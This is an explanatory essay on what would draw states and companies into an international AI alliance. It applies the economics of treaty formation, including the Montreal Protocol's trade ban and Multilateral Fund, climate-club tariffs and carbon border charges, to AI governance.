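# What would make states and companies join an international AI alliance: access, shared returns, a vote, and the cost of staying out

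## Why states join international bodies or stay out

An international AI alliance is an arrangement in which states, and in some designs companies, govern or build advanced artificial intelligence together. Proposals range from treaties with safety rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the time) to a single project that many countries would own. Two alliances have formed since December 2025: Pax Silica, which is built around an American offer of chips and AI, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which any state may join. All of these depend on members who are free to refuse. No world government can order a state into a treaty. As the economist Scott Barrett (1998) points out in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, international law has a norm that states keep the agreements they sign, but no norm that obliges them to sign.

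The founders of an alliance have to make membership worthwhile. Economists have studied how to do this since around 1990, mostly for pollution treaties, and much of what they found also applies to AI.

### Which parts of AI members can keep to themselves

Economists sort goods by whether anyone can keep others from using them (excludability) and whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry). A public good is neither excludable nor rivalrous. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples. A club good, such as a satellite network, is excludable but not rivalrous.

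Public goods invite free riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without sharing the cost. Blomquist and colleagues expect this in AI safety. A company that makes its systems safer bears the whole cost, while everyone, including its competitors, shares the benefit. A government that pays for safety research is in much the same position. Companies and governments therefore each spend less than would be best for all of them together.

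A lower risk of catastrophe is the clearest public good that an AI alliance could provide, because a disaster that does not happen spares non-members too. Published research reaches everyone as well, and so do open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Other parts of AI are excludable. A government can stop chips at the border. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can turn a customer away, and a jointly owned project can reserve its profits and votes for those who paid in. These can all serve as club benefits, meaning benefits that members receive and can deny to outsiders. (Chips and profits are also rivalrous, so a stricter vocabulary would call them private goods. The difference matters once a club grows, since each new member may leave less for the old ones.)

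Governments and companies can change whether outsiders can be kept from using a technology. Blomquist and colleagues describe the limits on technology transfer that the Biden administration moved towards in January 2025 as exclusion mechanisms, which could divide the world into AI haves and have-nots. A company that publishes a model's weights makes the model available to outsiders and cannot take it back. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a state might hesitate to share it even with countries whose systems it would like to be safer.

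### The participation condition

A state or company joins if it expects to be better off inside the arrangement than outside it. This is the participation condition, and it has four parts:

own share of the common benefit + club benefit + exclusion penalty avoided − cost of membership > 0

The first term covers only a state's share of the extra common benefit that its own membership creates. It excludes the common benefit that other members provide, because the state receives that whether or not it joins. An exclusion penalty is a loss that members impose on states that stay out, such as a tariff or a trade ban. The cost of membership includes fees, inspections and any freedom of action that a member gives up.

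States may stay out of an international body even when all of them would be better off if they all joined. Suppose there are ten identical states, and each one that joins gives up 10 units but provides a benefit of 3 to every state, including itself. If all ten join, each receives 30 and comes out 20 ahead. But each state is 7 better off staying out, however many others join. A state that joins alone loses 7, and once nine have joined, the tenth gets 27 by staying out and 20 by joining. Without a benefit reserved for members or a penalty for staying out, no state joins, and all ten end up with zero.

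Every state's choice reverses, whatever the others do, if the members-only benefit and the penalty for staying out add up to more than 7. Either one alone is enough if it exceeds 7.

Many club benefits depend on who else belongs, though. A shared market is worth more with more countries in it. Suppose that each member's club benefit is 1.6 for every member, counting the newcomer. A state that is deciding whether to join then faces these numbers:

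| Members if it joins | Payoff inside, before club benefit | Payoff if it stays out | Club benefit | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 0 | 1.6 | −5.4 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 27 | 16.0 | 9.0 |

A state gains from joining the club only if at least four others are already members. Before that tipping point, other states stay out and members would rather leave, but once four have joined, every remaining state wants to join. The same ten states, with the same payoffs, can therefore end up with no club or a club of ten, depending on whether someone can get the first four to join and stay until a fifth does.

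Existing members can also pay a newcomer to join. For example, if each of three members gains 3 when a fourth state joins, they gain 9 together and could pay the newcomer 7 to make up for its net loss from joining. Two members would gain only 6, which is too little to cover that loss.

A state's outside option is what it can get without joining, and in AI this varies widely. A country with its own chip industry and laboratories gives up less by refusing than one that has to buy both. A free open-weight model nearly as good as the alliance's hosted one reduces the value of access, and so does a rival alliance's offer. The fear of losing an AI race, which economists and strategists model separately, can make staying out look better or worse. Size matters too. If one of the ten states were large enough to get back 11 from its own effort instead of 3, it would pay the cost of 10 without any treaty.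 Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in roughly this position on AI safety, but they add that acting separately may also speed up the race between them.

### Why simple models predict coalitions of two or three

Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving (the internal condition) and no outsider would gain by joining (the external condition). The test comes from work on price cartels in the early 1980s. Without a club benefit, any coalition of the ten states above fails the internal condition if the remaining members keep contributing after one leaves. With the club benefit of 1.6 per member, the full coalition of ten meets it.

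Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, and Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, studied agreements without club benefits or trade penalties, in which members jointly choose the effort that is best for the group while each outsider does what is best for itself. Leaving such an agreement carries a modest penalty, because the remaining members then find it worthwhile to do less, which harms the leaver along with everyone else.

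The penalty is too weak to keep many countries in a treaty. Barrett later worked through an example in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem, and with no treaty each earns 3,800. If three sign, each signatory abates 120 units of pollution and earns 4,600, while each outsider abates 40 and earns 6,200. If a fourth country signed, each signatory would abate 160 and earn 5,600. The fourth would earn 600 less than it did outside, so it stays out. The treaty of three raises the world total from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would have raised it to 200,000.

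In this model, a treaty can hold no more than three members. Each member's effort grows in proportion to the number of members, *k*, and the cost of effort grows with the square of that effort. A country that leaves a coalition of *k* loses common benefits in proportion to 2(*k* − 1) and saves costs in proportion to (*k*² − 1)/2. Staying is worthwhile as long as the loss is at least as large as the saving, which is true only up to *k* = 3. This limit doesn't depend on the number of countries in the world, so the treaty would have three members whether there were ten countries or two hundred.

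In the ten-state example, each state contributes fully or not at all, the case Barrett's 1998 paper analyses, and the stable group is slightly larger. Members who decide jointly will contribute only if each comes out ahead, so 3*k* has to exceed 10 and they need at least four. If one of the four left, the other three would each lose 1 by carrying on, so they would stop and the leaver's gain would fall from 2 to 0. This gives each of the four a reason to stay. A fifth state would earn 5 by joining, but it already gets 12 outside. Barrett adds that if countries choose in sequence, the early ones refuse because the later ones will then have to contribute. Here the first six would stay out and the last four would join.

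If the cost of membership rises from 10 to 28, all ten states join, because nine would not carry on without the tenth. But each gains only 2, when it could have gained 20 at the lower cost. Barrett proves more generally that a treaty with no outside enforcement can keep nearly every country in only when there is little to gain from it.

The history of climate treaties roughly fits this pattern. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, notes that almost every country signed the 1992 climate convention, which contained no specific duty to cut emissions. Only 38 accepted emission ceilings under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Two treaties are a weak test, and the theory is sensitive to its assumptions. The FAO report compares four formulas for costs and benefits, and the number of countries in the stable treaty ranges from none to all, depending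 on the formula.

Whether a state leaves also depends on what it expects the others to do. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the small-coalition thesis with a rival thesis that a coalition of all countries is stable, on the assumption that one defection would end the whole agreement. In the ten-state example, a leaver would then drop from 20 to 0, so no state would leave. But the nine remaining states could keep 17 each by continuing without the tenth, and it is hard to believe that they would give that up to punish one state.

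### What makes larger coalitions possible

A minimum-participation clause puts such a threat in writing by letting a treaty take effect only after a set number of states have ratified it. The ten states could credibly set the number at four, since three would rather stop, but not at ten, because nine ratifiers would want to amend the text and go ahead. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, and infers that the clause may serve mainly to coordinate states rather than to deter free riders. Coordination still helps a club with a tipping point. If the club with the benefit of 1.6 per member opens only after five states have ratified, no state risks a loss of 5.4 by going first.

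Transfers can do more. Carraro and Siniscalco show that members can enlarge a coalition with payments out of their own gains, in some cases until it includes every country, but only with some form of commitment. In the example of the ten states, suppose that three have bound themselves to contribute and pay each of the other seven 7 to join. All ten are then members, but the three payers keep about 3.7 each while the states they paid have 27 each, so any payer that could get out of its promise would do so.

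Penalties, such as the tariff on non-members that the economist William Nordhaus has modelled for climate policy, make staying out less attractive and can remove the need to pay states to join. But penalties usually also hurt those who impose them, and Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, doubt that countries would carry out threats that damage themselves. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a new climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. The strength of the threat also depends on who has already joined, because losing access to one small market does little harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, discusses a scheme in which certified states would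 restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and expects that other countries would have a strong incentive to join if the United States and China adopted something like it.

A coalition can also attract members by tying the public good to a club good, so that a state that refuses to contribute to the first loses the second. Carraro and Siniscalco use the example of joint research and development, which has a complication that seems likely to matter for AI. Members of a research club gain an advantage over competitors, but the advantage shrinks as more countries share it. Past a certain size, members may prefer to refuse new applicants, leaving out some states that want to join. An alliance that offers scarce chips or early access to models could face the same conflict between attracting members and limiting how many states share those benefits.

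The newest work, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), models how a coalition forms when four countries can enter or leave an agreement one at a time. Pollution harms three of them but not the fourth. When there is no penalty for leaving, every sequence of moves ends in a coalition of two. A coalition of all four becomes stable if the penalty, in money or reputation, is at least 1.424, the amount the unharmed country would gain by leaving.

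However, the pairs also remain stable, because an exit cost keeps members in but gives outsiders no reason to join. In the example, all four countries come together only if the unharmed one starts the coalition, which has a 19% chance under the paper's transition probabilities. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose this route because all four do at least as well on it under the paper's rule for sharing the gains. They may be right, but countries in the model consider the exit cost only when they think about leaving, and a real government might well refuse to join because of that cost.

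Most of these models also allow only one agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco report that when countries outside a treaty can sign a different one among themselves, several blocs tend to form. In one version, fifteen identical countries split into a group of nine and a group of six. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) studies whether blocs would later merge, using a model where groups of states can sign further agreements with one another and side payments have no limit. In that model, an agreement that covers every state lasts once they reach it, partly because a member that pulls out cancels it for all.

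Reaching the full agreement is harder because everyone has to sign, and the gains they divide are measured from the situation on the day they sign. States that do well under the current blocs therefore have a reason to sign now, while the others have a reason to wait for a better baseline. Heitzig proves that the full agreement is reached when there are only three players, or when the dispute over shares is small compared with what each would gain from cooperating. With four or more players and a larger dispute, it is not known whether smaller blocs could keep forming and dissolving forever.

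## The Montreal Protocol: a trade ban on outsiders and a fund for members

Every state in the world has joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, although the simplest models of treaties predict only two or three members. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. CFC emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, as the OECD points out, so every government had a reason to let other countries make the cuts.

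Governments made the cuts anyway, and have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how AI treaties could handle exit, reports that no state has used its right to withdraw from the protocol.

Membership took two decades to become universal. Forty-five states and the European Economic Community signed the treaty, and 30 governments and organisations had ratified it when it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Ratifications reached 50 by November 1989 and 163 by 1997. The last states joined in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

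### The terms of 1987

The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from July 1993 and 50% below it from July 1998 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990).

The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifiers, accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had joined. The consumption requirement probably mattered more than the number of ratifiers, because it meant that a government that ratified early would not have to cut its own use while most of the large consumers carried on. By the deadline the ratifiers included the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and all twelve members of the European Economic Community. That was far more than the clause required, which fits Barrett's view that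 such clauses mainly help states coordinate.

Article 4 set out what would happen to states that stayed outside:

| Date in the 1987 text | Measure against non-parties |
|---|---|
| By January 1990 | Parties ban imports of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties |
| From January 1993 | Developing-country parties stop exporting these chemicals to non-parties; other parties must count such exports as their own consumption |
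| List due by January 1992, ban within a year of its taking effect | Parties ban imports of listed products that contain the chemicals |
| Decision due by January 1994 | Parties consider restricting imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them |

The rule on counting exports discouraged parties from supplying outsiders. If an American company sold 100 tonnes of CFCs to a non-party, the sale counted against the United States' own shrinking allowance. A 1990 amendment replaced this rule with an export ban for all parties, also from 1993. The last measure in the table could have applied much more widely, because electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, but in 1993 the parties decided it was not feasible.

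The parties could exempt a non-party from the import bans if they found that it was making the same cuts, observing the same trade rules and reporting its data. The bans were therefore aimed at free riding, and a government that objected only to membership could avoid them. A state that joined late did not get easier terms, since it immediately had to meet all the obligations that already applied to the founders.

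Article 5 let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay each control by ten years, and in the meantime their consumption could rise to that level. This allowance was generous for large, poor countries. China and India, with about 1.9 billion people between them in 1987, could together have consumed some 570,000 tonnes a year, around half of world consumption at the time.

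### The Multilateral Fund and the accession of China and India

Neither country signed. Both planned to supply refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households, and after the ten years they would have had to switch to substitutes that a few Western companies were developing. The industrial countries had also caused nearly all the damage so far. The 1987 text committed parties to "facilitate" aid and access to new technology, but it specified no amount of money and created no institution to provide it.

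The parties fixed this in London in June 1990, when they agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into it, and it covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. The first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. Everyone understood that this meant China and India, so the extra money was in effect a side payment to them.

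Developing countries also gained a larger say. The Fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest, and if it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in each group. The 1987 treaty had let the parties tighten the controls by a two-thirds vote if those in favour accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the big consumers. The London amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and other parties. This change protected poorer states, because such decisions bind even the members that voted against them.

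China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, and each accepted the London amendment when it joined. They kept the ten-year delay and became eligible for the Fund. The amended treaty states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on whether the promised money and technology arrive. A country that does not receive enough can notify the secretariat, and the other parties must then consider what to do before they treat it as a violator.

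The Fund has since become much larger. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries. The budget for 2024–2026 was $965 million, including about $526 million in new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on only $695 million for the next three years, including $360 million in new contributions, a fall of nearly a third. During the negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Donors seem less willing to pay now that every state is a member, although they also had substantial unspent money to carry over.

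### Evidence that the trade ban brought states in

Barrett's 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* gives the trade ban much of the credit. A state outside the treaty still benefits from a healthier ozone layer, and without a ban it may also attract factories that leave member states to avoid the controls. The ban deprives those factories of their export markets, and later of their supply of chemicals. This loss grows with each trading partner that joins, which gives the treaty a tipping point. The entry threshold helps ensure that enough large economies start together.

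Barrett considers this threat more credible than most trade threats because members had their own reasons to carry it out. Shutting out goods from countries without controls protected members' manufacturers from cheaper competition and stopped production from moving abroad. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett still recommends linking obligations to trade access, through separate climate agreements for individual industries.

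This argument depends on governments having responded to incentives. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, looked for evidence of this in the dates on which states ratified. Wagner modeled ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. One state's ratification can speed up others if governments gain more from joining once others have joined, or slow them down if governments would rather free ride on others' efforts. Wagner estimated the direction and size of this effect from the ratification dates, then used the model to simulate what would have happened under different conditions.

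States ratified the protocol sooner because other states had ratified it. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why states ratify environmental treaties, reports that this effect shortened the average time to ratification by 12%, or 208 days. Of the mechanisms Wagner examined, including trade, reputation and fairness, trade had the strongest effect, shortening the time by 11%.

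These figures imply that the average state would have taken about four years and nine months to join without the influence of others, and took about seven months less with it, a real but modest effect. The study assumes that membership becomes more attractive over time whatever other states do, so it is better suited to explaining when states joined than whether some would have stayed out for good.

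Trade ties also don't isolate the effect of the trade ban, because states that trade a lot with each other often coordinate for other reasons. Seven members of the European Economic Community and the Community itself deposited their ratifications on the same day, 16 December 1988. The treaty let the members meet their consumption limits jointly, but only if every member state joined. A statistical model can't easily separate that kind of joint decision from the fear of losing a market.

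Comparing treaties helps with this problem. Bellelli and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Eric Neumayer that covered six environmental treaties and 175 countries. The amount a country traded was related to ratification of the three treaties that restrict trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but made no significant difference for the other three, including the Kyoto Protocol. If trade worked only through general friendliness or diplomatic contact, it should have mattered for all six. Six treaties are few, and they differ in many other ways, but this is probably the best sign that the restrictions themselves had an effect.

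Later work is consistent with this. In *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found that trade liberalisation is associated with faster ratification of the Protocol's amendments.

Two 2016 studies in the survey, one of which covered 220 treaties, provide separate evidence for the Fund. They found that states are more likely to ratify agreements that offer financial help. The survey also reports that tighter obligations reduce participation, but in a study of 200 agreements, stricter monitoring and enforcement did not.

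### Cheap substitutes and willing producers

A rival explanation is that the ozone problem was easy to solve. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it nearly $3.6 trillion in benefits over the very long run, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. Barrett cites these numbers too. By these estimates, the United States was like the one large state in the earlier ten-state example that would pay the cost without any treaty.

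DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986. It expected the United States to regulate CFCs anyway and preferred rules that also bound its foreign competitors. It was also well placed to sell the replacements. European producers were more reluctant, and their governments at first argued for weaker controls.

This explains the founders' decisions well. The United States was one of the main countries pressing for the treaty, so it is unlikely to have ratified in April 1988 out of fear of a ban on its CFC exports. But the low costs were partly a result of the agreement. Substitutes for many uses were not yet on the market in 1987, and companies invested heavily in them after the treaty guaranteed demand for them.

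The rival explanation also explains less about countries that held no patents on substitutes and had more urgent uses for their money. For most of them, the ten-year delay and the Fund had made the cost of membership very low. Bellelli and colleagues report that a 2003 study of the Protocol by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg found only weak incentives to free ride. If so, a mild penalty would have been enough to persuade countries to join, but the same penalty might fail in a treaty with heavier obligations.

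China and India are the harder cases because they had the most to gain from cheap CFCs. They knew about the trade ban from 1987 but joined only after the London meeting had offered funding, so the ban was not enough by itself. Yet they also joined before the tougher restrictions of 1993 took effect, and China in particular had growing exports to protect. The timing is consistent with a decision based on both the money and the ban, but it does not show whether the money would have been enough alone.

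### Whether the parties ever carried out the threat

The protocol required parties to refuse CFC imports from non-parties starting in January 1990, when well over a hundred states had still not joined. This obligation took effect without a further vote, so governments did not have to decide to punish any particular state.

The trade ban probably stopped little trade, though. Most outsiders bought CFCs and did not sell them, so a ban on imports from them did not hurt them. The measures that could have hurt them came in 1993, when they lost supplies from members and export markets for goods such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. By then the largest potential targets had joined, so the parties never found out whether they would keep up a trade war against a populous country that refused.

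The absence of punished states fits equally well with Barrett's account, in which the threat of the ban worked, and the rival explanation, in which no threat was needed. Evidence that the ban had an effect must therefore be indirect, such as Wagner's and Neumayer's. It supports an effect on how quickly states joined and, more tentatively, on whether they joined at all.

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, to the substances the Protocol controls. Its own ban on trade with non-parties starts only in 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. The original treaty had 163 ratifications after ten years. Countries therefore joined the amendment at least as quickly as the original treaty, even though its trade ban was still years away.

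The amendment had an easier start because it drew on a Fund with decades of experience, and governments had already seen one phase-out succeed. They may also be looking ahead to the trade ban in 2033, since a manufacturer planning a new factory has to consider where it can sell in ten years. The 22 parties that have not ratified include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Libya. If the ban matters to them, they are likely to start joining as 2033 approaches, even with less money in the Fund.

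## Climate clubs: tariffs against countries that stay out

The Montreal Protocol's trade ban covered a few groups of chemicals and the products containing them. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every industry, so a similar ban to protect the climate would stop most trade. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed the milder penalty of a small tariff on everything non-members sell to members. Some proposals for AI treaties use the same idea.

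No group of countries has tried a full climate club, so the evidence comes from economic models, experiments with students, and two weaker arrangements that governments have set up.

### Nordhaus's proposal

Club members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of CO2. Each can reach it with a tax, tradable emission permits or both. Members also put the same percentage tariff on all goods imported from non-members, but not on goods from each other.

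The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into a product, because most emissions come from producing things that never cross a border. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in traded goods would hardly affect its coal power stations. A tariff on all goods can penalize a country for staying out even if it exports little that is carbon-intensive.

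Nordhaus also relies on a standard result in trade theory, that a large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the market. Members would therefore gain by imposing the tariff, which answers the objection that countries won't impose penalties that hurt themselves. But this holds only if outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus assumes they don't.

In one example, the other high-income countries have formed a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining, because it would pay for cuts that mostly benefit others. With a 4% tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade losses, while joining would bring it $36.7 billion from tariffs on the countries still outside. Overall, it would be $44.1 billion better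 off inside than outside. The gains from tariffs disappear once everyone has joined, but avoiding the trade losses would be enough on its own to make joining worthwhile.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions and 2011 data. The model combines four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. To find a stable club, a computer program starts with some set of members, picks a random group of regions and switches whether each one is in the club. It keeps the change if every region in the group gains, and repeats this until it finds no group that would gain by switching. This test is stricter than the usual one for a stable coalition, which considers only one country's move at a time.

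With no tariff, no region joins at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the program from the countries that had accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol, and without a tariff that group always fell apart. The results with a tariff depend on the carbon price:

| Carbon price per ton | Emission cut if all join | Participation with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions join at tariffs of about 2% or more |
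| $25 | 18% | 9 of 15 join at 1%, and all at about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 join at 2%, with no stable club; 13 join at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 join at 9%, with no stable club; some stay out even at 10% |

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of membership rises much faster than the penalty for staying out. Raising the price from $25 to $100 quadruples the emission cuts and multiplies their cost by about sixteen, but the tariff costs outsiders no more than before. Most regions then prefer to pay the tariff. When the club has few members, outsiders face the tariff in few markets, so the penalty shrinks. At medium tariff rates, the average carbon price worldwide is lower when the club demands $100 than when it demands $50.

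A tariff of a given size can therefore support only a limited obligation. It also works better on some countries than others. Across the 40 combinations that include a tariff, Canada joins in 88% and the EU in 83%, but India joins in 53% and South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on coal, in 45%.

### A model in which outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus proposes that governments amend trade law to prohibit retaliation against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, doubt that such a ban is credible. Governments keep tariffs low mainly because they expect other countries to retaliate, and a country that the club has just penalised has little reason not to.

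*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) models a climate club in which outsiders can retaliate, using 2014 data for 19 regions and 18 industries. A few founders commit to a carbon tax, free trade among members and penalties on outsiders. The other countries then decide whether to join, and those that refuse impose their own penalties on members. Each side chooses the trade taxes that benefit it most. These are typically equivalent to a tariff of about 17%, far above the 2% to 5% that produces most of the effect in Nordhaus's model.

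Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon tax at which every country joins and the founders still gain:

| Founders | Highest carbon tax per ton | Cut in global emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |
| Ideal worldwide tax, for comparison | $156 | 41.0% | 100% |

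The founders matter because, at first, the only penalty for staying out is tariffs in their markets. When the EU and the United States start a club at $53, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey gain by joining in the first round. Each new member also imposes the tariffs, which brings in countries that trade less with the founders. China joins in the fifth round, and Australia and India in the sixth.

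This result is more convincing than Nordhaus's because the club survives retaliation. But the rounds are steps in a calculation, and the model's founders cannot back out while they wait for others to join. Real founders would have to keep up a trade war with much of the world until enough countries joined. The United States has no national carbon price, so the first row of the table, with the EU as the only founder, is the closest to present conditions.

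The online research library Altiorem summarises a game-theoretic model in which sanctions stabilise large coalitions, but small ones may collapse if outsiders retaliate.

### Experiments with student groups

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the start-up problem with 600 students in Germany, who played in groups of five. In each round, players decided whether to contribute to a public good, and each earned more by keeping their money. They could also vote to link the public good to trade, in which case contributors and non-contributors stopped trading with each other.

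Linking made contributing worthwhile only if enough others also contributed. In the version with small gains from trade, a player who contributed alone earned 2 tokens, compared with 9 for not contributing. If the other four players contributed, the fifth earned 14 tokens by contributing and 13 by not contributing.

When a single vote was enough to impose the link, all 20 groups in this version adopted it at the first opportunity. Contributions averaged 58%, and earnings fell slightly, from 11.3 tokens in the earlier rounds without a link to 10.8. Under a second rule, the link took effect only if four of the five players voted for it, and those who had voted for it then had to contribute. Only 40% of groups linked at first, but every player in those groups contributed. By the last phase 75% had linked, again with full contributions. Averaged over all groups, earnings in that phase were about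 13 tokens under the second rule and 12 under the first.

Larger gains from trade made the link safer. Three contributors were then enough to attract a fourth, and most groups succeeded under either rule. But when groups that could impose the link with one vote started badly, they kept failing or gave up on the link in 15 of 18 cases. These results support a minimum-participation clause like Montreal's, particularly when the threatened loss of trade is small.

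*Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024) reports a harsher test with 315 students in Bologna. Each group had a small, a medium and a large player. Players could sign a treaty that committed them to contribute if another player did too, and to fine anyone who did not. Fining cost the punisher money, whereas Nordhaus's tariff is profitable for the country that imposes it, and players who were fined could retaliate. A fine took 8 points from the small player but only 2 from the large one.

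The cooperation rate was 56.5% with the club and 43.5% in groups that had neither treaties nor fines. But average earnings were lower with the club, at 13.7 points against 14.8, because the fines in both directions took away more points than the extra cooperation added. The small player lost most, earning 12.8 points instead of 15.3, while the large player earned slightly more. A club can therefore increase contributions and still leave its participants worse off if outsiders keep refusing. Students playing for about 12 euros are a rough substitute for governments, but they had 30 rounds to learn that exchanging fines reduced their earnings, and many continued to do it.

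### The G7's club without a tariff

Germany promoted a climate club during its G7 presidency in 2022. The G7 leaders backed the plan in June and adopted its terms in December. The club had 36 members, including Chile, Indonesia and Kenya, by its full launch in December 2023.

Members work on common ways to measure emissions from industries such as steel and cement, and help developing countries find money and technology for cleaner factories. They do not have to adopt a carbon price, and they put no tariff on outsiders. As with the 1992 climate convention, countries give up little by joining or by staying out, so the club's growth is no evidence for or against Nordhaus's theory.

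### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU penalises high-carbon imports but has not built a climate club around the penalty. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism puts a carbon price on imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The full system began in January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only reported emissions (Resources, *Carbon Borders and Global Signals*). Importers must now buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, and the first certificates, covering 2026 imports, go on sale in February 2027. The charge will reach its full level in 2034.

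The EU designed its carbon border tax to stop factories from moving abroad to avoid European carbon prices. The tax also rewards other governments for pricing carbon, because importers can deduct a carbon price already paid where the goods were made. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of CO2 and the full EU price is €80 per tonne of CO2. If the exporting country has no carbon price, the importer owes the EU €160. If that country charges €30 per tonne of CO2, its treasury collects €60 and the EU gets €100. The total charge is the same either way, so the exporting country's government has a reason to collect part of it.

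This is a weaker incentive than Nordhaus's tariff. A government can keep the revenue by pricing carbon only in the few industries that export to Europe, and a country that sells none of these goods to the EU faces no pressure.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that carbon border taxes achieve little by themselves. If every government added the border taxes that suited it best to its own carbon tax, global emissions would fall by a further 1.3%, about 3.4% of the further cut that full cooperation would achieve. Industries that trade little of their output cause more than 80% of emissions from production, and border taxes barely affect them. The taxes also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which makes fuel cheaper in countries without a carbon tax. Finally, in the model firms pay tax based on their industry's average emissions, so a cleaner factory saves nothing. This applies less to the EU,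 which tries to measure individual producers' emissions.

The model's border taxes also give no credit for carbon prices paid abroad, so the estimate leaves out the main way the EU charge could work, which is by getting other governments to adopt carbon prices.

### Whether other countries have responded

Carbon pricing is spreading. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and emissions markets, seven more than a year earlier. All large middle-income economies now have or are planning one. Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026) lists new systems in India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam, and forthcoming ones in Brazil and Turkey.

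It is harder to tell how much of this the EU caused. Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* finds that carbon pricing has grown especially since the EU took up the border charge, but other policies changed in the same years. Vietnam wrote a carbon market into law in 2020, before the European Commission published its draft of the charge. The European Commission's *How EU climate diplomacy is driving carbon pricing around the world* (2026) describes how the EU also helps other countries set up carbon pricing, and some governments may have responded to that help too.

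A better test is whether countries with more exports at risk responded more strongly. *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), from the Brussels economic research institute Bruegel, reports early signs that the charge is spreading carbon pricing, mainly to high- and upper-middle-income countries whose trade is exposed to it. That pattern is better explained by the charge than by a general rise in concern about the climate.

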